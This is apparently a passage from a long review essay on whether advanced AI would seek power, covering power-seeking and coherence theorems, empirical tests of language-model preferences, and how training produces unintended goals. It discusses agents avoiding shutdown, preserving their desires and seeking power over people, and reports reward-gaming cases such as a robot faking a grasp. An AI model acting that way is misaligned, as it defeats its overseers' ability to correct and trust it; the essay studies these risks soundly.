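Thorstad raises three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorems in an argument for catastrophe. The first is that the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, while the argument requires that agents seek enough power over people to disempower humanity permanently. Shutdown avoidance would help to explain why people could not stop an agent that was already trying to take over, but not why the agent was trying.

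One could argue that an agent keeps more options open if it takes resources from people who might interfere with it. Thorstad answers that getting rid of people could also close off options, since there would be fewer agents to interact with. Calling an agent "power-seeking" in Turner and colleagues' sense does not show that it would take resources from people, since the term also covers an agent that puts itself in the best position to save whales.

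Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved theorems directly about resources in 2015. In their model, which Thorstad (2024) examines in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the universe consists of separate regions and an agent can move resources between them. The agent will strip a region of resources if it is indifferent to that region and this lets it do better elsewhere. It will also strip a region it cares about if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there. In their illustration, each region is a row of bits. The agent gains a unit of energy by scrambling a 1, and can use that unit to turn a 0 into a 1 elsewhere. It tries to maximise the number of 1s, weighted by region, so it scrambles 1s in low-weight regions to create more in high-weight regions.

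This comes much closer to a conflict with people, but it depends on the weights. Thorstad points out that if designers give the region where people live a high weight, the agent will move resources into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had argued that even an agent that cares about our region would rearrange it to suit its own preferences, and that we would be unlikely to enjoy the result. That could well be true if the agent's preferences were very different from ours, but that difference is an assumption, which the theorems don't prove.

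### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection reverses the counting argument by replacing the single shutdown state with a hypothetical "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In one of these states, the agent might count sheep.

In the two-button example, suppose the first button now leads to a Dreamland with ten possible outcomes, while the second still leads to pi, sand or paperclips. If each of the thirteen outcomes is equally likely to be the machine's favourite, there is a ten in thirteen chance that it prefers Dreamland. By the same reasoning that led us to expect the machine to stay on, we should now expect it to retire to Dreamland.

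Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive replies. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger has an easy technical solution. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the ten outcomes were practically the same and value them equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second reply, but it gives up the method of counting states. If ten harmless states can count as one, we can infer little about how likely an agent is to avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

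The second reply is surely correct about an agent that wants paperclips, since none of the ten outcomes contains any. A defender might add that the outside world offers an enormous number of outcomes that really differ from one another, while a computer that is turned off does not. This is plausible, but it adds a premise about which differences an agent is likely to care about, and the original count was supposed to work without one.

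### Goals an agent could have had

The third objection is that an agent acts on its own values, even if most rearrangements of those values would favour something else. Thorstad suggests that the theorems are meant to show how easily an agent could have turned out differently. If most rearrangements of its values favour avoiding shutdown, an agent that accepts shutdown seems to have turned out that way by luck.

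Thorstad tests this idea on a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. In the example, Thorstad values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two values would make Thorstad a robber, but that does not show that Thorstad could easily have become one. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 ways to assign the four values to the four options. In 18 of them a crime is the best option, the same proportion that favoured staying on in the button example. But having more crimes to choose from hardly makes Thorstad more likely to commit one.

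The analogy shows that the number of rearrangements is not a probability. Turner and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they think it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The objection applies less to Krakovna and Kramar's result, which considers only swaps that the training data cannot distinguish. Even so, goals that fit the same data may not be equally likely to result from training on it.

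### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

Gallow grants the assumption Thorstad rejects, that a superintelligent agent has random desires, and asks what follows. Gallow represents these desires by giving each possible world, meaning each complete way things could turn out, a number for how much the agent likes it. The numbers are random in the sense that every world has the same expected number, each number is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below that average, and learning how much the agent likes one world reveals nothing about how much it likes another.

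In a single decision between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. With three or more acts, a bias appears towards acts that leave less to chance. The agent's expected utility for an act A is the sum of D(W) × P_A(W) over all worlds W, where D(W) is how much it likes a world and P_A(W) is the probability of that world if it does A. If the numbers D(W) all come from the same normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, then this expected utility has a standard deviation of

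σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²)

The score of an act that leads to one world for certain has a standard deviation of σ. For an act that could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability, the standard deviation is half that, because good and bad worlds tend to average out. Acts whose outcomes are certain therefore score extremely well or badly more often, so they are more likely to score highest. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent's chances of choosing each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%.

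Two more biases appear when the agent makes a series of decisions. The first is towards having more choices later. Suppose the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait and choose from nine others tomorrow. If nothing else matters, today's prize is the best of the ten only one time in ten, so by the same reasoning as in the button example, the agent will probably wait.

The other is towards keeping its desires. Suppose the agent will soon choose between A and B, and could first change its desires so that it was sure to choose A. If it keeps its present desires, it can choose whichever of the two it now prefers. Since it may also like or dislike the change itself, the comparison is between one random number (the value of getting A after the change) and the larger of two others (the values of getting A or B without it). If all three come from the same distribution, keeping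 its desires is the better choice two times in three. Gallow expects the same mechanism to operate in many decisions, but does not claim that the result holds in all of them.

Gallow finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which are survival, cognitive enhancement, technology and resources. A bias towards later choices can work against survival. In Gallow's example, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six risk of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Since playing opens up more possible choices, an agent with random desires is more likely to play, all else equal. Cognitive enhancement might leave more to chance, because an agent cannot easily predict what it will decide once it is cleverer. There could be a bias for or against eliminating humanity. A world without people might be more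 predictable, but people's response to the attempt would be hard to predict, and other agents tend to create more decisions to make.

Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

One critic objected that Gallow's models contain no actions that resemble acquiring resources or improving technology, which benefit an agent later by increasing what it can do. Gallow replied that an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of two complete plans. There may be more plans that involve gaining power, which would bias the agent towards them, but these plans may also leave more to chance, which would bias it against them. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

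The critic then pointed out that even if all complete plans are equally likely to be the best, the best plan can still be likely to start in a particular way. Suppose nine of ten complete plans begin with gathering resources, and each of the ten is equally likely to be the best. The agent will then begin by gathering resources nine times in ten.

This second point weakens the claim that resources are not convergent, because that claim does not follow from complete plans having equal chances. We would also need to know whether resources multiply an agent's options in the situations it will actually face. Critics also questioned the independence assumption, since an agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will presumably also like a world with a million and one.

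### Tarsney's decision trees

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow and Thorstad, and is more sympathetic than they are to instrumental convergence. Turner and colleagues' agents collect rewards at every step, whereas Tarsney's move through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events, and care only about the final outcome. Tarsney's agents can value the outcomes in any way, but they always maximise expected utility, which real systems may not do. Tarsney draws their goals at random, without favouring any outcome in advance, and allows every pattern of preferences except complete indifference. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney does not assume that the values of different outcomes are independent.

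A strategy for moving through the tree gives each final outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. There are several ways to make "wider" precise, and they lead to different predictions about an agent that has to choose between situations A and B:

| How A gives more power than B | What an agent with random goals will do |
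|---|---|
| A offers all of B's lotteries and some others | It is more likely to choose A |
| A offers all of B's lotteries, with room to adjust each one slightly in every direction | It is certain to choose A |
| A offers a copy of B's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and some others | It is at least as likely to choose A |
| A offers such a relabelled copy, with room to adjust each lottery slightly in every direction | It is more likely to choose A |

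The room to adjust matters because it lets the agent move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. If this kind of power is available, the agent will also accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

Tarsney uses these results to recover some of the goals on Bostrom's list. If an agent is destroyed, the only lottery left to it is what happens without it. If it survives, it can usually get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others as well. Free information cannot reduce an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore it. The argument for resources is weaker, since it assumes that they help bring about any outcome. These arguments also set aside what an agent must give up to gain survival, information or resources, and in practice most choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

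When neither situation contains the other's lotteries, even in relabelled form, there may be no answer to which gives more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations could predict the choices of agents with random goals. A case with four outcomes shows why. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the rest with 1/6 each. Now consider two agents:

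- An easily pleased agent values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Ruling out the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while raising a good one gives it only 5/6.
- A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and three at 0. Ruling out a bad outcome gives it 1/3, while raising the good one gives it 1/2.

Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, nobody can say which option a random agent would probably choose.

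This problem is smaller when an agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser could do better, whatever its goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Such an agent might make large sacrifices or take large risks to get such power, unless its prospects were already very good. In a world like today's, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and seeking it is dangerous, instrumental convergence may have much less predictive power. Tarsney's results therefore apply most strongly to an agent that could become a singleton.

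Even absolute power in this sense need not reduce anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person's power would limit another's. Tarsney expects something similar among agents with conflicting goals, but leaves open when seeking power would involve disempowering others.

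### Where the authors agree

Turner and colleagues, Thorstad, Gallow and Tarsney agree that the proofs are correct but disagree about how much the theorems should worry us. They accept that, if no outcome has an advantage at the start, possible goals tend to favour keeping options open. None of them thinks this alone shows that advanced AI would disempower humanity.

They also agree that predictions about real systems need more information about those systems' goals. Thorstad asks for assumptions about how an agent learns and is trained. Gallow calls for empirical work on which desires, if any, future systems will have. Tarsney wants well-supported estimates of how likely different goals are and of the drawbacks and risks of seeking power over people. But Tarsney adds that the exact figure may not matter much, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power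 is more than enough to worry about.

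## Whether capable systems must act like agents with consistent goals

The power-seeking theorems mostly describe agents that choose the best option by the standard of some fixed goal. Real AI systems might not work like this. A system could rank outcomes in a way that goes round in circles, want different things in different conversations, or have nothing that deserves to be called a goal. A line of reasoning known as the coherence argument aims to rule this out for advanced systems:

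1. An agent that does not maximise expected utility will accept some series of choices that is certain to leave it worse off.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not accept sure losses.
3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility.

"Worse off" means worse by the agent's own standards, so the argument is supposed to work whatever the agent wants. People who use it usually add that an expected utility maximiser will pursue goals in the ordinary sense, and so will have Bostrom's instrumental reasons to gain resources and protect itself.

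### Money pumps and Dutch books

Omohundro's example of circular preferences was a system that kept travelling between three cities. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay for Arbital, Yudkowsky shows how such preferences can also cost money. A diner prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Suppose the diner has a slice of mushroom pizza and $10, and will pay one cent to swap any slice for one they like better. They pay a cent to swap mushrooms for pineapple, another to swap pineapple for onions, and a third to swap onions for mushrooms, which leaves them with the kind of slice they started with and $9.97. After 333 rounds of this process, which philosophers call a money pump, they have a mushroom slice and one cent.

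No set of scores could describe the diner's preferences, since onions would have to score higher than pineapple, pineapple higher than mushrooms, and mushrooms higher than onions. Ranking the three toppings in any of the six possible orders would have prevented the loss. The argument therefore requires only that the diner's preferences be consistent, whichever toppings the diner likes best.

Beliefs can lead to sure losses too. Suppose someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin lands heads, and 70 cents for one worth $1 if it lands tails. If they buy both, they spend $1.30 and get back $1 however the coin lands. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

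Inconsistency can be wasteful even if nobody exploits it. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If the administrator pays for the transplant but not the machine, buying the machine instead would have saved two more lives and $900,000. An administrator who wastes nothing will behave roughly as if a life had a consistent price, even if they find the idea offensive and never think of a number.

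### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem establishes the first premise. The best-known candidate is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, like those that Tarsney's agents choose from. An agent's preferences fit expected utility maximisation if and only if they satisfy four axioms, which *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses as a test for language models:

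- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, if everything else about the two gambles is the same.

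The theorem does not concern losses. Dutch book results do, but they apply to beliefs rather than preferences. Defending the first premise would require a money pump against every agent that violates any of the four axioms. The pizza example is a money pump against agents with circular preferences. Thornley argues that there is no convincing money pump against agents that violate completeness, and notes that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson assumes completeness in his money pumps for the other three axioms.

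An agent violates completeness when it has a gap in its preferences, which is not the same as indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar.

This seems to make the agent exploitable. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either A or A−.

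1. The agent has A, and someone offers B in exchange. The agent does not prefer A to B, so it may accept.
2. The same person then offers A− in exchange for B. The agent does not prefer B to A−, so it may accept again.

It now has the egg without the dollar, although it could have kept both. Thornley's solution is a rule against choosing any option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. The agent gave up A in the first trade, so it refuses A− in the second and keeps the album. This never requires it to act against its preferences, because it did not prefer A− to B. Thornley shows that the rule works generally for an agent that has transitive preferences, knows which trades are coming and plans ahead. Such an agent gives up an option only if at least one of the things it could get later is no worse.

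The agent avoids the loss without maximising expected utility. If it were maximising expected utility, A and B would have equal expected utility because it prefers neither, and so would A− and B. A and A− would then also have equal expected utility, but the agent prefers A.

Thornley's example does not show that AI systems will have gaps or follow the rule. A system with gaps and no rule could lose a dollar at a time, and its developers might respond by filling the gaps. But contrary to the first premise, they could choose to add the rule instead.

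### Does maximising utility require goals?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects to the last step, from maximising expected utility to having goals. Even a robot that only twitches maximises some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the robot's next action. The utility function U(h, a) equals 1 if a is what the robot's program would do after h, and 0 otherwise. The robot always scores 1, and any other behaviour would score less, so it maximises this function perfectly, but it has no use for money or computers. If it breaks down and stops twitching, we can write a function that rewards breaking down at exactly that moment.

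The same method works for any behaviour, including the pizza diner's. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares such cases to paying for a flight to Paris and then a flight home. The traveller ends up back where they started with less money, but the airline has not exploited them if they wanted to visit Paris.

Together, Shah's and Thornley's objections pose a dilemma for the coherence argument. If a utility function can cover whole histories, everything maximises one, including Thornley's agent, and the conclusion predicts nothing. If it can cover only outcomes, such as which item the agent ends up with, the conclusion is much stronger, but Thornley's agent is a counterexample to the first premise.

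Yudkowsky replied to Shah that the argument was always about systems that people actually produce. When training scores a system on later outcomes, strategies that go round in circles score poorly and tend to disappear. Yudkowsky thinks this is also why most animals behave as if they had ranked what they want. A preference for an exact sequence of twitches would not survive such training.

This is a good reason to expect advanced systems to care about outcomes, but it rests on facts about training rather than on the coherence theorems. Shah had already made that point, and he thinks people probably will build goal-directed systems. The disagreement matters because developers could change a tendency that comes from training, but not one that followed from a theorem.

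### A pressure towards consistency

Grace defends the weaker claim that advanced systems will face pressure towards consistency, even if no theorem guarantees they will be consistent. Shah shows that coherence rules out no behaviour, but it could still make some behaviour much more likely. Grace also argues that what matters is whether a system's behaviour fits its actual preferences, not whether an observer could invent preferences to fit the behaviour.

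Grace's example is a digital assistant that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to a $7 version that adds morning classes, and finally takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for evenings only, when the ordinary membership cost $5. We could say that the assistant wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these differently each time, then both it and its makers have a reason to change its behaviour.

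Grace describes three ways in which this pressure could act. An agent might correct its own preferences, its designers or its training might correct them, or consistent agents might outcompete inconsistent ones. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which Grace also wrote, lists roughly what it would take for an agent to correct itself:

- It can detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if the inconsistency involves many preferences at once.
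- The likely losses are large enough to be worth preventing.
- It responds to those losses by trying to become consistent. (It could instead conclude that losing the money was fine, since it approved of every trade.)
- It is able to change its own preferences.

If these conditions hold, Grace expects the agent to become a less conflicted version of itself. An agent that values a red ball at between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, rather than develop a strong preference for one particular sequence of trades. It will also waste less effort working against itself, which makes it more goal-directed in the ordinary sense.

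Nobody knows how strong the pressure towards consistency is. Grace points out that people remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. The pressure may be stronger for a commercial AI system, since anyone with an account can test the same system thousands of times and share any exploits they find. Language models do not yet avoid sure losses. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites 2025 work in which Chadwick and colleagues constructed both Dutch books and money pumps against them.

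### Measuring the preferences of language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models become more consistent as they become more capable. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between two at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly and with the options in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first.

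They then looked for cycles like the pizza diner's among random sets of three outcomes. If a model chose by tossing a coin, a quarter of these sets would contain a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to describe each model's choices with a single utility function. They gave every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some randomness. The probability of choosing x over y is then

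P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the difference into a probability using a bell curve. These utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

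The formula treats any inconsistency as random variation around one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests that assumption. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, a common version of the assumption implies that it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. All the models tested broke this rule too often for any single ranking with random noise to explain. Several rankings predicted their choices better than one. A model could therefore have few outright cycles in its preferences and still lack a single set of values.

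Forcing a model to answer "A" or "B" also hides any gaps in its preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models, which could also answer "equal preference" or "depends". When asked about their preferences in general terms, they gave one of these neutral answers 48.2% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. This does not show that they have gaps in Thornley's sense, since "equal preference" could mean indifference and "depends" could be a reasonable request for details. To test for such gaps, researchers would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model then preferred it.

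Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a similar test using outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, from least to most desirable, and kept the 100 sets whose order another model reliably confirmed. They compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A consistent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. They counted how often this held across all seven versions.

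On average, models passed 59.5% of the time. The best result was 80.1%, from Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, meaning that the model worked through the question before answering. The models were not confused about which versions were better, since they put two versions of the same outcome in the right order about 97% of the time. Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning helped more than size:

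| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning did not help every model, and GLM-4.5's score fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with it. More capable models were not always more consistent. Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than the largest GPT-5.4 model scored with reasoning, despite being much smaller and older.

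The test is strict, because a model fails if there is even one case where it chooses a better version less often than a worse one. Most choices did move in the right direction overall. Ajayi and colleagues are right that this falls short of a consistent set of values, but the models' preferences were far from random.

A newer study supports the original finding. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of questions or work tasks and made them carry out whichever they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences, with fewer cycles. Some of these preferences probably did not come from deliberate training. For example, models tended to choose the shorter version of a tedious task, such as sorting words alphabetically, and avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

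These results are compatible. Wang and colleagues and Mazeika and colleagues looked for contradictions among fixed options and found fewer in more capable models. Ajayi and colleagues changed the options and found no clear improvement with size. A model may rank a familiar list consistently without having values that extend reliably to new cases. The coherence argument depends on consistency in new cases, because an advanced system would constantly face choices that nobody had tested.

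### Whether models act on their preferences

An agent in the single-agent model also has to act on its preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models do. They first confirmed that a single ranking could predict the choices of seven models, with 94.4% accuracy on choices they had held back. Then they asked the same models to write essays, grant summaries and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

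The promise made no detectable difference. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about what chance would produce. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged the models to try hard, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models were capable of better work. The models did respond to some consequences, since they produced worse work when winning would fund something harmful.

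A model might not believe in the sponsor, or might have learned to do its job equally well for everyone. Either way, a consistent ranking did not motivate the model's behaviour here. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, models' preferences did decide which task they performed. But choosing between two tasks on request is very different from working towards an outcome unprompted.

Other researchers try to measure goal-directedness directly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a model's tendency to use its abilities towards a goal. The researchers measure the relevant abilities on small subtasks, then check how fully the model uses them in a larger task, so that they can tell whether a model failed because it lacked an ability or because it didn't use one it had.

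In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also looked inside a model as it moved through a grid towards a target. They found a rough internal map of the model's position and the target's, and its moves broadly fitted that map. This is better evidence of a goal than Shah's utility function for the twitching robot, because the model represents the target and uses that representation to choose moves. But the researchers had given it the target, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether models have lasting goals of their own.

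### Consistency of beliefs

An expected utility maximiser needs consistent probabilities as well as consistent preferences. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models by calculating how much a gambler could be sure of winning from them. They showed each model 60 days of a share's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall within various ranges.

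In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 for one range, 0.3833 for the range next to it, and 0.8167 for the two combined, although the separate probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A gambler could buy bets on the two separate ranges, sell a bet on the combined one, and make a profit whatever the share did. If each winning bet paid a third of a dollar, the profit would be about 1.1 cents.

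The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the money staked against GPT-OSS-120B to 20% against Mistral Small 3.2. More consistent models tended to make more accurate forecasts, although models differed much less in accuracy than in consistency. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make the same model far less consistent, increasing the guaranteed profit tenfold. Questions about two shares or several days at once also increased it.

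Andrews proposes similar tests for preferences, based on theorems that give the exact conditions under which a set of choices fits some utility function. For example, if a model buys grocery basket A when it could have afforded basket B instead, then buys B when A would have been cheaper, no ordinary utility function explains both choices. In an earlier study that Andrews cites, GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 on a test of this kind, though it chose between only two goods at a time. Andrews also proposes testing whether beliefs and preferences fit together, which apparently nobody has yet tried on language models.

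Andrews suggests using such tests in training, by penalising a model for inconsistent answers. This would be a deliberate version of the pressure Grace describes, and it could make models more reliable. But the agent that wants only digits of pi would pass every test, and Andrews stresses that the training would not improve models' goals.

### Errors on longer tasks

The tests of preferences and beliefs use short questions, but a system that seized power would have to pursue the same aim through a very long series of actions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' mistakes on longer tasks look like the pursuit of a wrong goal or like disorder. They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

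error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A system that competently pursued the wrong goal should have a low share, because it would keep making the same kind of error.

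Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain part of this, but the pattern also appeared between shorter and longer attempts at the same task, even though the longer attempts were about as successful.

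The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models became more consistent in their errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they stayed the same or became less consistent. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of various sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. Larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, which means they learned where to go sooner than they learned to follow a steady path there.

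Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results only partly support this. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, that share rises from 40% to 67%, even though both kinds of error have fallen. Variance can also come from ignorance, since a model that doesn't know the answer to a chemistry question may guess differently each time, whatever its goals are.

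Developers can also reduce variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. They doubt that this would work as well for actions in the world, which often can't be undone and retried. But an agent that checks its progress and corrects its mistakes could reach the same end by a different route each time.

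The largest limitation is that these tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believe training aimed at roughly the right thing. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may learn to pursue it more consistently. Hägele and colleagues expect bias of this kind to dominate as models improve, and recommend more research on how training objectives go wrong.

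## Which goals training produces

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis leaves open which goals an intelligent system is likely to have. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), defends the thesis by working out what would follow if it were false. If no highly intelligent system could have the goal of calculating pi, then a society that badly wanted to build such a system would fail even with a million years and huge resources, which is very hard to believe. But Armstrong adds that a particular team will build the first advanced systems, using particular methods, and will probably aim at a narrow range of goals. For that team, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone will not give a system good goals.

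### Goals as if drawn at random

Many arguments for catastrophe nevertheless treat a system's goal as if it were drawn at random from all possible goals. *The problem* (2025), an introduction to the danger by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, makes a typical version of this argument. MIRI accepts that nobody can predict exactly what a superintelligence would do, but does not find this reassuring, because it thinks most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us, and most of the states of the world it could aim for would be incompatible with human life.

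The chance that training produces a safe goal depends on which goals training favours, as well as on how many possible goals are safe. Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals and only 10 are safe. A random draw would produce a safe goal 1% of the time. If training made each safe goal 1,000 times as likely as each unsafe one, the chance would be about 91%, even though 990 of the possible goals would still be unsafe. Training could also favour unsafe goals, which would reduce the chance to below 1%.

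Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence could care deeply about people, but they doubt that current methods would produce one that does, because developers have so little control over which goals a system ends up with. MIRI does not think that training picks those goals at random.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope disagrees in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He expects AI systems, like human minds, to occupy only a small corner of the space of possible minds, because they learn in ways that resemble human learning and mostly from text that people wrote. Real data often occupies only a small part of the space of possibilities. Almost every possible arrangement of pixels is meaningless static, for instance, but a system that learns from photographs will rarely produce static. According to *Will artificial superintelligence kill us*, the computer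 scientist Scott Aaronson similarly proposes a "practical" version of the orthogonality question, about which values are likely to result from training on material made by people.

A small range of goals can still include dangerous ones. Armstrong points out that human motives alone range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and that many people used to enjoy public executions. If Pope is right, a future system is unlikely to care only about digits of pi, but it could want power or revenge, as people sometimes do.

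### Two routes to an unintended goal

Researchers usually distinguish two ways training can go wrong. One is reward misspecification, in which developers reward a system for something other than what they want. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read all the medical research and thought of millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every person several kinds of tumour to run the trials as fast as possible.

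Real systems have learned to earn rewards without doing what researchers wanted. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), describe researchers who wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to turn the brick upside down instead of stacking it. Having people judge the results does not always prevent this. One system that people rewarded for grasping a ball learned to hold its arm between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

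In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the system learns a goal that matches it only under training conditions. Langosco and colleagues trained a system to open chests with keys in a game with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a game with many keys and few chests, it collected keys for their own sake. Nearly every key had helped to open a chest during training, so a system that wanted only open chests would have behaved much the same as one that also wanted keys.

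The same researchers trained a system to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It tended to go for the gem. Both choices were equally consistent with its training, which hadn't established whether colour or shape mattered. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem relies on the same kind of ambiguity between goals.

The key collector suggests a route to power-seeking that does not depend on instrumental convergence. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that if training can turn a useful means into an end, a system might come to want power for its own sake, and would then seek it even when it served no other goal.

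MIRI expects goals to go wrong in this second way, and compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured only the spread of an organism's genes, but people ended up wanting many other things, including sweet and fatty food. Those tastes led people to nourishing food until technology made junk food possible. The comparison shows that a precise standard of success can still produce imprecise goals. But MIRI concedes that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, and developers can examine a system and change its training, which evolution could not do.

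Thorstad doubts that training will produce catastrophic goals, partly because the known cases of misgeneralisation are far too mild to threaten humanity and often involve very simple systems. Thorstad expects the problem to shrink as systems become more capable and train in more varied settings. One of Langosco and colleagues' experiments gives a reason for caution about the effect of varied training. A system that was supposed to find cheese in a maze learned to go to the upper right corner, where the cheese had been during training. Some of this tendency remained even when the researchers also trained it with the cheese in other places. That system was also very simple, though, so the experiment does not refute Thorstad's prediction about more capable ones.

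### Giving instructions in ordinary language

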